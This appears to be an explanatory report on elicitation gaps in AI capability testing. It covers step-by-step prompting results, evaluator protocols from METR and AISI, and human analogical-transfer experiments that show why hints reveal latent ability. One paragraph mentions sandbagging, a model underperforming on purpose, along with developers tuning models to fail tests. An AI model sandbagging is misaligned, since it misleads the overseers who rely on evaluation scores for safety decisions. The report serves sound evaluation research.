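# Elicitation gaps in capability evaluations: how hints, reminders and scaffolding reveal latent abilities

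## What an elicitation gap is

An elicitation gap is the difference between an AI system's score on a test and the score it could get with better prompting, tools, computation or training. The idea belongs to capability evaluation, which tests what a system can do, as opposed to what it usually does. Elicitation means getting a system to show an ability it has. A latent ability is one the system has but does not show in a given test.

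The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the UK government. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common elicitation techniques. Testers write prompts that encourage a model to plan or to break a task into parts. They also give the model a command line or internet access, have it produce several answers and keep the best, or run it inside software that makes it revise its work. AISI compares the gains from such techniques to those from training a model with five to twenty times as much computation.

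An elicitation gap exists only where using an ability would have raised the model's score. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from three commercial models and found none in which a problem went away by miracle or unexplained coincidence. The same models supplied such endings in 80 to 87% of trials when asked for them directly. The evidence is thin, since Shigemura did all the labelling alone and added the direct requests afterwards as a check. Even so, the missing endings don't count as an elicitation gap, because nothing in the original prompts made a miracle the better answer.

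### The gap as a difference between two scores

Let $c$ stand for a test condition: the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the computation allowed and any extra training. Let $A(c)$ be the model's average score under that condition. The gap is

$$G(c) = A^{*} - A(c)$$

where $A^{*}$ is the best score the model reaches under any condition in a stated set $S$, at a cost within a stated budget $B$:

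$$A^{*} = \max \{ A(c') : c' \in S,\ \mathrm{cost}(c') \le B \}$$

The set and the budget do a lot of the work in this definition. The elicitation guidelines of METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, aim at the score that is likely to be within reach given "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the level at the effort a motivated bad actor would make, and concedes that some further improvement is always possible, so that no clear boundary marks where elicitation should stop. Two evaluators can therefore report different gaps for the same model and both be right. (Nobody can try every condition either, so any estimate of $A^{*}$ has errors of its own.)

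In the best-known example, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of that period, arithmetic word problems from the MultiArith benchmark. When the model had to answer at once, it got 17.7% of them right. The researchers then put "Let's think step by step" before the answer, let the model write out its working, and fed that working back to it with a request for the final number. Accuracy rose to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

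The phrase contains no arithmetic, and extra words alone do not explain the effect, since "It's a beautiful day" gave 13.1% on MultiArith and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%. Other prompts scored higher than 78.7%. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automatic search for better wordings, which found one that reached 82.0% with the same model. In tests by Kojima and colleagues, eight worked examples in the prompt raised the score to 93.0%, while eight examples that gave answers without working raised it to only 33.8%. The gap for the plain question is therefore 61.0, 64.3 or 75.3 points, depending on which of these conditions the evaluator includes in the set.

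One of the jumps in the same experiments is an artefact. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step phrase seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But rewording the closing request for an answer, with no reasoning, gave 54.3%, which is about what guessing would yield. The first score was probably low because the answers were in the wrong format, and fixing that revealed little or no ability.

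Reasoning models no longer need the phrase, because developers train them to write a long chain of working before they answer. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that the same model can fail a problem when it has a small allowance of working and solve it when it has a larger one. Results therefore depend on the reasoning setting, which researchers often don't report. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited the academic literature that tests language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on or off. They argue that a capability claim without its test setup is a claim about a testing configuration. In the notation above, such papers give $A(c)$ and omit $c$. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so their audit does not show how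 many of the published conclusions would change.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

A success under one condition shows that the model can succeed and gives a lower bound on $A^{*}$. If the model fails, the evaluator learns $A(c)$ for that condition, but $A^{*}$ could still be higher. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, the evaluator must claim that it would fail under every condition in the set, including those that nobody tried.

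Successes can also mislead, because the model may have seen the answer in training, guessed correctly, or benefited from a scoring fault. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that passing one test does not establish a capacity, just as failing one does not rule it out. Still, these explanations become unlikely when a model correctly solves twenty varied, newly written problems, whereas twenty failures under a single prompt may all have the same trivial cause.

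Failure is weak evidence even about $A(c)$. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) considers a model that fails a problem 128 times out of 128. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of failing every time is $(1-p)^{128}$, which falls to 5% only when $p$ reaches roughly 3/128, or 2.3%. A model with zero recorded successes might therefore solve the problem about once in 43 attempts. At that rate, someone who can make a thousand attempts and easily check the results would expect about 23 solutions. This bound applies only to repeated attempts under the same condition, so it doesn't limit how often the model might succeed with a different prompt.

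All this matters most where a low score serves as evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a developer promises extra precautions for any model that reaches a threshold $T$ on a test of dangerous skills. For the model to be safe without them, $A^{*}$ has to lie below $T$. The test shows that $A(c)$ lies below $T$. Since $A^{*} = A(c) + G(c)$, the argument goes through only if

$$G(c) < T - A(c)$$

that is, only if the gap is smaller than the margin by which the model missed the threshold.

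METR's example evaluation protocol (2024) treats run-to-run luck and the elicitation gap separately. If the safety argument needs 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold, and the confidence interval still includes the threshold, the evaluator must run the tasks again or treat the model as above it. More runs reduce the uncertainty from luck but don't reduce the elicitation gap. For the gap, the protocol has the evaluator adjust the score for further elicitation and consider whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the result.

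Underestimating a model's capabilities is more serious once the model is deployed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a case in which a developer releases a model widely after little elicitation, and somebody then finds a technique that reveals the safeguards were too weak. According to *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, people have drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release. METR's *autonomy evals guide* notes the opposite risk, that its procedure may overestimate a model if evaluators excuse real failures as easily fixable.

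The failures at issue are unintended and occur when the test or prompt does not bring out what the model can do. A model would also show a gap by the formula if it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or if its developer had tuned it to fail the test. In those cases, however, something is working against elicitation.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive science has had a version of this distinction since the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence from performance in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf, two philosophers, apply it to language models and define both terms without referring to what a model "knows". Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. For example, a student may pass a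 test only by cheating, or prepare well but panic and fail.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a model with a good score lacks the competence being tested, but seldom that a model with a bad score has it. Millière and Rathkopf call overlooking the second possibility auxiliary oversight, and they give three kinds of reason why a competent model may fail. The test may require something unrelated to the ability in question. The model may have too little computation available when it answers, like a student who gets a sum wrong in her head but solves it with pen and paper. Or one mechanism inside the network may interfere with another that would have produced the right answer.

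Grammar tests can impose an irrelevant demand. An experimenter can ask a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and have it reply with a number, or can directly check which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, found that the direct check often gives better results. Answering the question requires a skill beyond tracking grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes locating a model's competence in its probabilities and treating its prompted answers as its performance. Consistent with this distinction, *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), which measured linguistic competence from inside the models, reports that training models to follow instructions improved their performance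 but barely changed their measured competence.

That proposal works well for grammar, where the two candidate sentences are short and known in advance. It is much less useful for a task like repairing a server, which has no single correct string whose probability could be measured.

This approach also invites the objection that no failure would ever count against competence, because an advocate could blame any failure on some auxiliary factor. Millière and Rathkopf answer that both successes and failures are "defeasible evidence", which further findings can overturn, and that the most direct way to settle a case is to look for the interfering factor inside the model. Evaluators can rarely do that. The formula for the gap is a more modest solution because it replaces "ideal conditions", which nobody can specify, with a list of conditions and a budget, so that a claim about $A^{*}$ can at least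 turn out false.

### Four steps between holding a solution and using it

A gap is a single number, and it gives no hint of where the failure occurred. Suppose a model has to repair a JavaScript program that puts a February date on January's invoices. JavaScript numbers the months from zero, so a programmer who writes 1 for January gets February. That fact is the source, the thing that contains the solution, and the faulty program is the target. Between them lie four steps:

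1. The source is stored. Asked how JavaScript numbers the months, the model answers correctly.
2. The source is active while the model works on the invoices, either in the text in front of it or in its internal computation.
3. The model recognises the source as relevant to this particular fault.
4. The model applies it and changes the right line correctly.

Both people and models can succeed at the first step and still fail at a later one. The psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak found that many people who had just read a story containing a solution did not use it until the experimenter told them it might help. For a language model, "recognises" is shorthand for a pattern in behaviour, and the four steps may not correspond to four separate processes in the network. Distinguishing the steps is useful because different kinds of help act on different steps.

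| Help | In the invoice case | Step it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | The tester first asks how JavaScript numbers the months, then presents the program | Activation |
| Relevance hint | The tester adds that the earlier answer bears on the fault | Recognition |
| Content hint | The tester states the rule about months, or gives the corrected line | Storage, or part of application |
| Scaffold | Software lets the model run the program, search the manual and try again | Activation and application |
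| Fine-tuning | The tester trains the model further on date errors | Any of the four |

The steps are less separate than they appear in the table. A relevance hint usually also reminds the model of the source, so a gain from the hint can be attributed to the third step only if a reminder alone has already failed. The step-by-step phrase of 2022 mostly affects application. It gives the model room to compute without reminding it of any fact. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that models of this design cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass.

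When a tester gives content hints, part of the score comes from the tester's help. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, defines two success rates for tasks that depend on earlier subtasks. Natural capability is the model's success rate when the tester supplies nothing, and intrinsic capability is its rate when the tester supplies correct results for the earlier subtasks. If the first were 20% and the second 90%, the model could do the last step well, but we wouldn't know whether it could ever have produced the earlier results by itself. METR makes a similar distinction in its guidelines. An evaluator may put generally useful facts, such as today's date or how the tools work, into every prompt, but a model that needs a hint specific to one task has failed that task.

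A scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and retries, can also add resources that the model lacked. A model that never stored the rule about months could look it up in the manual and fix the invoices. That success belongs in $A^{*}$ if the users the evaluator is worried about would have the same tools. But it is evidence about the model and its tools together, and much weaker evidence that the model had a latent ability. Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty in a harder form. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that elicits structure a model already has from fine-tuning that teaches it something new, and notes that both can raise accuracy. To tell which has occurred, an evaluator needs another measurement besides the score, such as how much the model had to learn from the examples to reach it.

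## People who remember a solution and do not use it

Experiments on people give the clearest evidence that a solver can remember a solution and fail to use it. Unlike in most tests of language models, the experimenter supplies the solution and can check that the person remembers it.

Many of these experiments use a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker (1945), which researchers have also given to language models such as GPT-3. A doctor has a patient with a malignant stomach tumour. The doctor cannot operate, and the patient will die unless the tumour is destroyed. A certain kind of ray would destroy the tumour at high intensity, but it would also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through. At low intensity, the ray would harm neither. How can the doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour without harming the healthy tissue?

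One good answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time. Each ray is harmless along its path, but together they are strong enough to destroy it where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants thought of this "dispersion" solution, both after prompting from the experimenter. More suggested sending the rays down an open passage such as the oesophagus (29%) or opening a way through to the tumour (40%), although the problem rules out an operation.

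Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, wrote a military story with the same solution. A general needs his whole army to capture a dictator's fortress in the middle of a country. The dictator has mined every road to it. Small groups can pass safely, but a large force would set off the mines. So the general divides his army and sends each group down a different road, timed so that they all reach the fortress at the same time.

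| The general's story | The radiation problem |
|---|---|
| A fortress in the middle of the country | A tumour inside the body |
| The general's army | The doctor's rays |
| The whole army on one road would set off the mines | One strong ray would destroy healthy tissue |
| One small group cannot take the fortress | One weak ray has no effect on the tumour |
| Small groups on many roads arrive together | Weak rays from many directions meet at the tumour |

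The story and the medical problem don't match exactly. The mines in the story would blow up the army, but nothing threatens the rays. The story also describes many roads spreading out from the fortress, whereas the solver of the medical problem has to come up with the idea of several routes to the tumour.

### What a hint changed

Gick and Holyoak thought that a person who had stored a story in memory could still fail to find it, to notice that it bears on the problem, or to apply it. Their first three experiments dealt with application, so everyone who had worked on a military problem knew that it might help and could look back at it.

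In Experiment I, all ten students who had the general's story gave the dispersion solution, three of them after a further prompt. None of the ten students without a story did. The experimenter talked with the students throughout and could have steered them, so Experiment II used written booklets. In Experiment II, 76% of the 47 students who read the story gave the solution in full or in part, compared with 8% of the 50 students without a story. Another 45 students read a version in which the general divides his army so that the whole country can see a parade. His solution is the same, but his problem is less like the doctor's, and 49% of this group succeeded.

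In Experiment III, students had to solve the general's problem themselves. Of the 22 who thought of dividing the army among the roads, only 9 (41%) then gave the dispersion solution for the tumour, even though they had a hint and could see their own answers. A hint that an earlier solution is relevant therefore doesn't guarantee success, since the solver still has to adapt it to the new case.

Experiment IV tested what happens without the hint. All 27 participants first memorised three stories for a recall test, with the general's story in the middle. The other two, about wine merchants and a pair of twins, were no help with the radiation problem, which everyone got after a short break. For twelve people, the instructions included an extra sentence to the effect that "one of the stories you read before will give you a hint". Eleven of the twelve (92%) gave the dispersion solution, compared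 with three of the fifteen people (20%) who did not get that sentence.

Both groups remembered the story about equally well. When the story was divided into 43 short statements, people with the hint recalled 32.1 on average and people without it recalled 33.5. Twelve of the fifteen people without the hint said they had not thought of using the stories. Spontaneous transfer, the use of a source that nobody has pointed out, may have been rarer than 20%, because two of the three people who succeeded without the hint gave incomplete solutions and said they had not considered the stories.

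The gap here is 72 points, and a single sentence with no military or medical content was enough to close it. The groups are very small, though. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to nearly 100% for people with the hint and from 4% to 48% for people without it. The hint almost certainly helped, but the true difference could be well below 72 points. (Like most relevance hints, the sentence was also a reminder.)

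In Experiment V, Gick and Holyoak dropped the two irrelevant stories and had everyone attempt the radiation problem first without a hint and then with one. Among the 37 people who read the general's story, 43% gave the dispersion solution before the hint, and 76% had given it by the end. The first figure slightly overstates transfer, because 20 of the 37 had worked on the problem before reading the story and two of them had already solved it. Without those two, the figures are 14 of 35 (40%) and 26 of 35 (74%).

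Extra attempts alone do not explain the rise, because a control group of ten people who read an irrelevant story produced no new solutions on their later attempts. The rate of unprompted success was 20% with the other stories and about 40% without them, but with groups of this size the difference could easily be chance (p = .10).

A later replication, Bauernschmidt's Purdue University dissertation *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, found an even starker result. It compared people who had the story and a hint, people who had only the story, and people who had no story. The first group did significantly better than the other two, and people with the story but no hint did no better than people who had never read it.

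### Candles and riddles

Gick and Holyoak warned that one medical problem and a few military stories are a narrow base, but other researchers had already seen the same failure with a different task. *Problem-oriented training promotes spontaneous analogical transfer* (Needham and Begg, 1991) describes a study in which Weisberg, DiCamillo and Phillips (1978) asked people to attach a candle to a wall. The solution is to use a box as a platform. Some participants had first memorised a list of word pairs that included "candle" and "box". Only those who knew that one of the pairs was relevant solved the problem more often than people who had seen no list.

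Perfetto, Bransford and Franks (1983) found the same with riddles. Participants first judged whether various statements were true, and some of the statements nearly gave away the answers. Again, only the people who knew that the statements were relevant did better than a control group. In one riddle from later work of the same kind, a man has married twenty women in his town, all of them are alive, he has divorced none of them, and he has broken no law. Someone who has just read that a minister marries several people each week has little left to work out.

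These tasks require no mapping between distant subjects, since a person doesn't have to work out that a box corresponds to anything else. People's failure to use the general's story therefore can't be due only to the distance between warfare and medicine.

Extra time may replace a hint in some versions of the riddle task, but the evidence conflicts. According to Needham and Begg, Bowden (1985) gave people two minutes per riddle instead of 40 seconds, and those without a hint then solved as many as those with one. Ross, Ryan and Tenpenny (1989) changed the order of the riddles and again found no transfer without a hint.

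### When source and target look alike

People sometimes apply a solution they remember to a new problem without a hint, and they do so much more often when the new problem resembles the old one. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, distinguished surface similarity, which involves features that can change without affecting whether the solution works, from structural similarity, which involves features that determine which solutions will work.

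The source story described a physics laboratory that repairs the filament inside a sealed lightbulb by aiming several weak beams at it from different directions. In two versions the beams were lasers, which resemble X-rays, and in two they were ultrasound, which resembles them less. The researchers also varied the reason for using several beams. Either one strong beam would break the glass, much as a strong ray would damage healthy tissue, or the laboratory had no machine strong enough. Sixty-two students, in groups of 15 or 16, each read one version, did some unrelated reasoning problems, and then tried the radiation problem.

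| Version of the lightbulb story | Solved before the hint | Solved by the end | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser, strong beam breaks the glass | 69% | 75% | 6 |
| Ultrasound, strong beam breaks the glass | 38% | 81% | 43 |
| Laser, no machine is strong enough | 33% | 60% | 27 |
| Ultrasound, no machine is strong enough | 13% | 47% | 34 |

The first two groups were about equally able to use their story once they knew it was relevant. Before the hint, they had performed very differently, even though the only difference between their stories was that one used lasers and the other ultrasound. An observer who saw only the first attempt would have badly underestimated the second group.

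Averaged over the four versions, the surface change cut unprompted success from 51% to 26% but barely changed total success (68% versus 64%). The structural change lowered both. Holyoak and Koh conclude that surface features mostly affect whether people find the source, while structural features also affect whether they can use it. They suggest that each feature shared with the target adds activation to a stored memory, which becomes available once the total passes a threshold. A distant source shares few features, so it often stays below the threshold however well the person has learned it.

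Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) also found that surface similarity makes people more likely to retrieve a source. They suggest that memory might work this way because, for our ancestors, "if something looked like a tiger, it probably was a tiger" (quoted in Trench, Rivas and colleagues, 2020, *Spontaneous and Voluntary Analogical Retrieval During Problem-Solving and Hypothesis Generation*). Appearances were usually a good guide, so relying on them did little harm.

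Surface similarity doesn't always keep people from retrieving a more useful source. Two experiments in *Analogical Reasoning During Hypothesis Generation* gave people a competing item that looked more like the target but matched its structure less well. When people had to explain a phenomenon, the competitor did not make the better match harder to retrieve.

### Comparing sources and working on them

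A second story can also help. Gick and Holyoak (1983) had people read two stories with the dispersion solution, such as the general's and one about a fire chief who has many people throw water from all sides at once, and then write down how the stories were alike. Before any hint, these people solved the radiation problem more often than people who had read only one such story. In the same experiments, adding a diagram or an explicit statement of the principle to a single story seldom led people to use the solution without a hint.

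Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, repeated the experiment with a group that read both stories but didn't compare them. Before the hint, 47% of people who had compared the stories succeeded, against 16% of those who had not. By the end, 68% and 74% had succeeded, respectively. Comparing the stories therefore made people more likely to use them unprompted, but there was no sign that it helped them do better with a hint.

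This benefit can largely disappear after a delay. Spencer and Weisberg (1986) found very little unprompted transfer when an instructor presented the radiation problem later as a class demonstration. Catrambone and Holyoak put about half an hour of unrelated questionnaires between the stories and the problem, and only 11% of the people who had compared stories solved it before the hint. After a week, 7% did. Neither rate is distinguishable from the roughly 10% of people who solve it without a story. With a hint, total success rose to 71% after half an hour and 47% after a week, so many of them still remembered enough to solve the problem.

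Catrambone and Holyoak had to combine several changes to get students to transfer the solution after a week. In their last experiment, 23 students worked through three sources and answered detailed questions that directed them to the shared features. The researchers also used a version of the radiation problem in which the rays reach the tumour "all at once". A week later, 17 of the 23 (74%) gave the solution before any hint, and 21 had given it by the end. Because the changes were made together, we cannot tell which was responsible. The new wording also comes close to a content hint, because acting all at once is part of the solution.

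How people study a solved problem also affects whether they use its solution later. Needham and Begg gave 60 students five stories, each with a problem and its solution. Half tried to memorise the stories, and half tried to work out why the solutions were correct. The experimenter then explained every solution to both groups. Both groups went on to try five new problems that had matching solutions and that few people can solve unaided. Without a hint, the memorisers solved 69% of them and the others 90%. The second group's own explanations had almost always been wrong, so trying to explain the solutions seems to have helped even when the students failed.

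In recall tests, however, Needham and Begg found the opposite pattern, with people who had studied the stories for memory remembering them better. Anyone using recall to predict which group was more likely to use the material would therefore have chosen the wrong one. Even the memorisers' 69% is far above the 20% in Gick and Holyoak's Experiment IV. One likely reason is the experimenter's explanation, since the advantage of problem-oriented study shrank greatly when the experimenter only repeated the story. It is less likely that people caught on while working through the new problems, because 21 of the 30 memorisers solved the first one.

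### Meeting the source after getting stuck

In most of these studies people see the source first and the problem afterwards. Outside the laboratory people often meet the problem first, as when someone gives up on a problem and later comes across something that would solve it. Christensen and Schunn (2005), in *Spontaneous Access and Analogical Incubation Effects*, studied this order with 40 students, who had 45 minutes for eight puzzles and could move between them freely. Every five minutes the experimenter interrupted with another puzzle, shown with its solution, and asked the student to rate its difficulty. Half of these extra puzzles had the same underlying solution as a puzzle the student had left unsolved.

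Students eventually solved 53% of the abandoned puzzles that were followed by a matching puzzle, against 17% of those followed by an unrelated one. Half the time they turned straight back to the relevant puzzle. Some students probably realised what the interruptions were for, which would have turned the later ones into hints. But even when the researchers excluded cases where a student had already realised this, students went back to the right puzzle far more often than their usual page-turning would predict. They had spent an average of about 3 minutes 49 seconds on the puzzles they returned to at once, against 2 minutes 12 seconds on the others.

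The study shows that people can use a source they see after getting stuck. It doesn't show that this order is better, because no group saw the matching puzzles first. Gick and Holyoak's Experiment V compared the two orders and found no difference. By their own reports, about 35% of people in each group used the story unprompted. But the groups had only 17 and 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

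Rivas, Leon and Trench (2024), in *Dynamics of Analogical Retrieval*, returned to the question with a larger sample. Participants had to explain why a litre of alcohol and a litre of acetone make only 1.9 litres when mixed. They also read a story about building a tennis court with two sizes of stone, in which the small stones fill the gaps between the large ones. Of those who tried the problem first, 37% said the story had reminded them of it. Of those who read the story first, which is the usual order, 15% said the problem had reminded them of the story. Once the researchers pointed out the connection, 71% of the first group and 74% of the second could explain the mixture.

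This is better evidence for an effect of order than Experiment V is against one, but it is still weak. Rivas and colleagues excluded eight people from the liquids-first group because they had found the answer or felt fairly sure of one, but excluded nobody from the other group. If none of those eight had been reminded, including them would lower that group's rate from 37% to 30%, and the difference between the orders would no longer be statistically significant.

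### Telling people to search their memory

Gick and Holyoak's hint was to use a particular story. Trench and colleagues tested a weaker instruction, which was to search memory for anything similar, without naming a source. In their study, 140 students read three stories during a psychology lecture. The second was about a fire in a botanical garden. A single powerful jet of water would have ruined the plants, so the fire chief used several weak pumps from different directions.

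The students got the radiation problem from different experimenters 30 to 45 minutes later. Half of them first spent ten minutes reading about how analogies help solve problems, with two examples. They were also instructed to try to remember analogous situations, from medicine or any other field, before writing each solution.

The prompt made almost no difference. Of the students who had learned the story properly, 39% with the prompt and 37% without it reported that the fire chief had come to mind. With 61 and 63 people in the groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 14 points in the wrong direction to 20 points in the right one. A modest benefit is still possible, but an effect on the scale of Experiment IV is not. (The two studies measured different things, since Trench and colleagues counted people who thought of the story and Gick and Holyoak counted people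 who solved the problem.)

Trench and colleagues point out that the two instructions set very different tasks. The relevance hint removes most of the search, because someone who knows that one of three recent stories will help can try each in turn. Someone told only that analogies are useful has to search a lifetime of memories without knowing which one matters.

Another explanation, from Trench and colleagues, is that people trying to solve an open-ended problem already search for similar cases, so telling them to do so adds nothing. Results from other tasks give this some support. In their second experiment, students who had to propose explanations for a phenomenon recalled distant sources more often when prompted to look for analogous phenomena. Trench and colleagues also describe a study by Martinez-Frontera (2015) in which such a prompt greatly increased retrieval when people were building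 persuasive arguments.

Searching memory more deliberately does not necessarily change what people find. In *Spontaneous and Voluntary Retrieval of Base Analogs During Persuasive Argumentation*, people who searched on purpose still tended to retrieve sources that looked like the target. If the useful source looks nothing like the problem, telling someone to think harder about similar cases may only produce more of the wrong ones.

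### Laboratory tasks and everyday analogy

These findings may understate how well people use what they know. Kevin Dunbar recorded plenty of spontaneous analogies among microbiologists working in their own laboratories. Christensen and Schunn cite such work as a reason for caution about their own rather artificial task. They also argue that earlier studies made spontaneous transfer look smaller than it is by always comparing it with performance after a hint. A rate that looks low next to the 90% reached after a hint can still be well above what people would manage with no source at all.

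The objection is partly right. But many of the analogies Dunbar recorded were between cases that shared surface features as well as a principle, and Holyoak and Koh's results would lead us to expect analogies like these. A record of the analogies scientists use also doesn't count the ones they miss. In an experiment, the researcher knows that a person has a useful source in memory, and so can see when that person fails to use it.

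Studies that ask people to produce analogies have a similar problem. Blanchette and Dunbar (2000) found that people who had to argue a case by analogy drew on surprisingly distant subjects. Trench and colleagues note that in such studies the researcher can't tell whether someone retrieved a stored case or made one up on the spot. Making one up is a real skill, but in the radiation experiments people fail to retrieve a case they have already stored.

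Laboratory tasks can also overstate how readily people use a solution they remember. When participants read a story and a problem minutes apart in the same session, they may guess that the two are related. Holyoak and Koh estimate that only about 20% of people in the early experiments with the radiation problem transferred the solution spontaneously, and that even they may have been responding to the set-up.

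One experiment tested whether students would use a solution they had learned in an ordinary class. Some introductory psychology classes at the University of Michigan used a textbook that explained the radiation problem and its solution, and others did not. Three to seven days after the first group had discussed the problem in class, students from both groups came to a laboratory and worked on a problem about repairing a lightbulb with a laser. Nobody mentioned the course to them. Of the 21 students who had studied the radiation problem, 17 (81%) found the solution, compared with one of the 10 who had not.

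Seventeen of the 21 students found the lightbulb solution, a much higher rate than in most of the radiation experiments, although the delay was longer and the setting had changed. The two problems were also very similar, and the students had learned the radiation solution from an illustrated explanation and a class discussion. Three of the four students who missed the lightbulb solution also failed the radiation problem, so they had probably never learned its solution, and at most one student knew it and did not use it.

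## Recalling the source and seeing that it is relevant

Gick and Holyoak's hint reminded people of the stories they had read and also made clear that one of the stories was relevant. Either effect could explain why so many more people then found the solution. The studies with candles and riddles have the same ambiguity, because they also compared people who knew that the earlier material was relevant with people who got no help.

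Two students could both fail the radiation problem without a hint, but for different reasons. One might never think of the story about the general. The other might remember it but assume it belongs to an unrelated memory exercise, and go back to thinking about the rays. If both solve the problem once the experimenter says that a story will help, their scores are identical. A reminder that only mentioned the general might help the first student, but it would add nothing for the second, who had already thought of him.

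Interviews and recall tests cannot distinguish the two. Most people without a hint in Experiment IV said they had not thought of using the stories, and both of our students could truthfully say that. A recall test shows that people have stored the story, but someone can recite on request a story that would never have come to mind otherwise. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs a group that is reminded of the story without any hint that it is relevant.

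### A reminder that leaves out the connection

Anolli, Antonietti and colleagues (2001), in *Accessing source information in analogical problem-solving*, ran seven experiments with such groups. People read a story about an artificial lake (the source) and then tried the light-bulb problem (the target). The good answer is to aim several weak beams at the filament, as in Holyoak and Koh's laboratory story.

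Each group had 20 people, and all of them read the lake story. The control group got no further help. The reminder group was reminded of the story during the light-bulb task, without any cue that the two were connected. The hint group was told that the story and the task were connected. Another group got both the reminder and the hint.

In Experiment 1, the reminder produced one more solver than no help (three people against two), and the hint produced nine more. The 5-point difference between reminder and control means little by itself, since with 20 people per group the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 points worse to 27 points better. The experiment could easily have missed a useful effect of reminders.

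Anolli and colleagues therefore designed the other six experiments to give the reminder a better chance, but it still did not help. The reminder might have failed earlier because the story came to mind too soon and faded before the solver needed it, or because people thought of the lake in general and not the part that contains the solution. Experiments 2, 3 and 4 therefore moved the reminder progressively closer to the target problem and directed people's attention to the relevant aspects of the story. Experiments 5, 6 and 7 gave the story and the problem shared surface features to make the correspondence easier to see.

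| Help given after the lake story | Experiment 1 | All seven experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 80 (11%) |
| Reminder | 3 of 20 (15%) | 24 of 240 (10%) |
| Hint | 11 of 20 (55%) | 85 of 140 (61%) |
| Reminder and hint | 13 of 20 (65%) | 23 of 40 (58%) |

The right-hand column adds up the groups, a calculation made for this report and not a result from the paper. On these totals, the reminder changed success by about −1 point compared with no help (95% interval roughly −9 to +7), while the hint raised it by about 50 points. Adding the reminder to the hint also made no clear difference, as one would expect if the hint already directs people back to the story.

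The pooled interval is too narrow because it treats people who saw different versions of the materials as one sample. There were also only four control groups for the twelve reminder groups, so at most four of the seven experiments could have had their own control group, and part of the comparison is between experiments. One version of the reminder could have helped a little while the others did not. Such a version would be hard to identify with 20 people in each group. Even if the true rate were 10% in every group, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of the twelve reached 25% by luck. But only a very unusual mixture of versions could hide an effect close to the size of the hint's.

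The result is more surprising than it may look, because a reminder from an experimenter is seldom a pure reminder. Someone who has to think about a lake in the middle of a problem about a light bulb might well wonder why, and guess that the lake is a clue. Any such guessing would have made the reminder look more effective than it was. (It could also have gone the other way, if people took the reminder for a separate memory task and put the story aside once they had finished.)

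### What a failed reminder implies

The reminder acts on activation and the hint acts on recognition, two of the four steps between holding a solution and using it. This does not necessarily mean that activation works by itself and only recognition fails. Anolli and colleagues come close to that conclusion when they say that their first experiment suggests the lack of spontaneous transfer "does not depend on failure in activating source information".

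A small model shows why that goes too far. Let $a$ be the chance that a person brings the source to mind unaided, $r$ the chance that someone with the source in mind sees that it is relevant, and $m$ the chance that someone who knows it is relevant can carry the solution over. Let $b$ be the chance of solving the target without using the source at all. If both kinds of help bring the story to mind for everyone, and the hint also settles the question of relevance, then

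$$P_{\text{control}} = b + (1-b)\,a\,r\,m$$

$$P_{\text{reminder}} = b + (1-b)\,r\,m$$

$$P_{\text{hint}} = b + (1-b)\,m$$

We first assume that nobody can solve the light-bulb problem without the story, so $b = 0$. The pooled results then give $m = 0.61$ and $r = 0.10/0.61$, or about 0.16, which means that about one in six of the people who could have used the story saw unaided that it was relevant. The estimate for $a$ is about 1, which would mean that everybody remembered the story without help. But this estimate is a ratio of two small percentages, and the data are also compatible with a value of about 0.55, which would mean that nearly half the people did not remember the story without help.

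Now suppose that 10% of people can solve the problem without the story. The reminder group did no better than that, so $r$ is zero. Then $a$ drops out of the first equation, and the control group's score would have been the same however many people remembered the lake.

We can't tell from the experiments which of these cases is closer to the truth, because the control group had also read the lake story. Its 11% is the success rate of people who had a source but no prompt to use it, rather than of people who had no source. One of the ten Michigan students who had not studied the radiation problem solved a similar light-bulb problem. This suggests that $b$ is near 10%, but a sample of ten is compatible with anything from under 1% to 45%.

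So the experiments give good evidence that $r$ was low for this story and this problem, but very little about $a$. If people don't see that the story is relevant, helping them remember it cannot raise their scores, even if they often forget it. Likewise, if an evaluator restates a fact in a language model's prompt without adding that it matters, and the score doesn't change, that is little evidence about how often the model recalls the fact unaided.

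### Two parts of access

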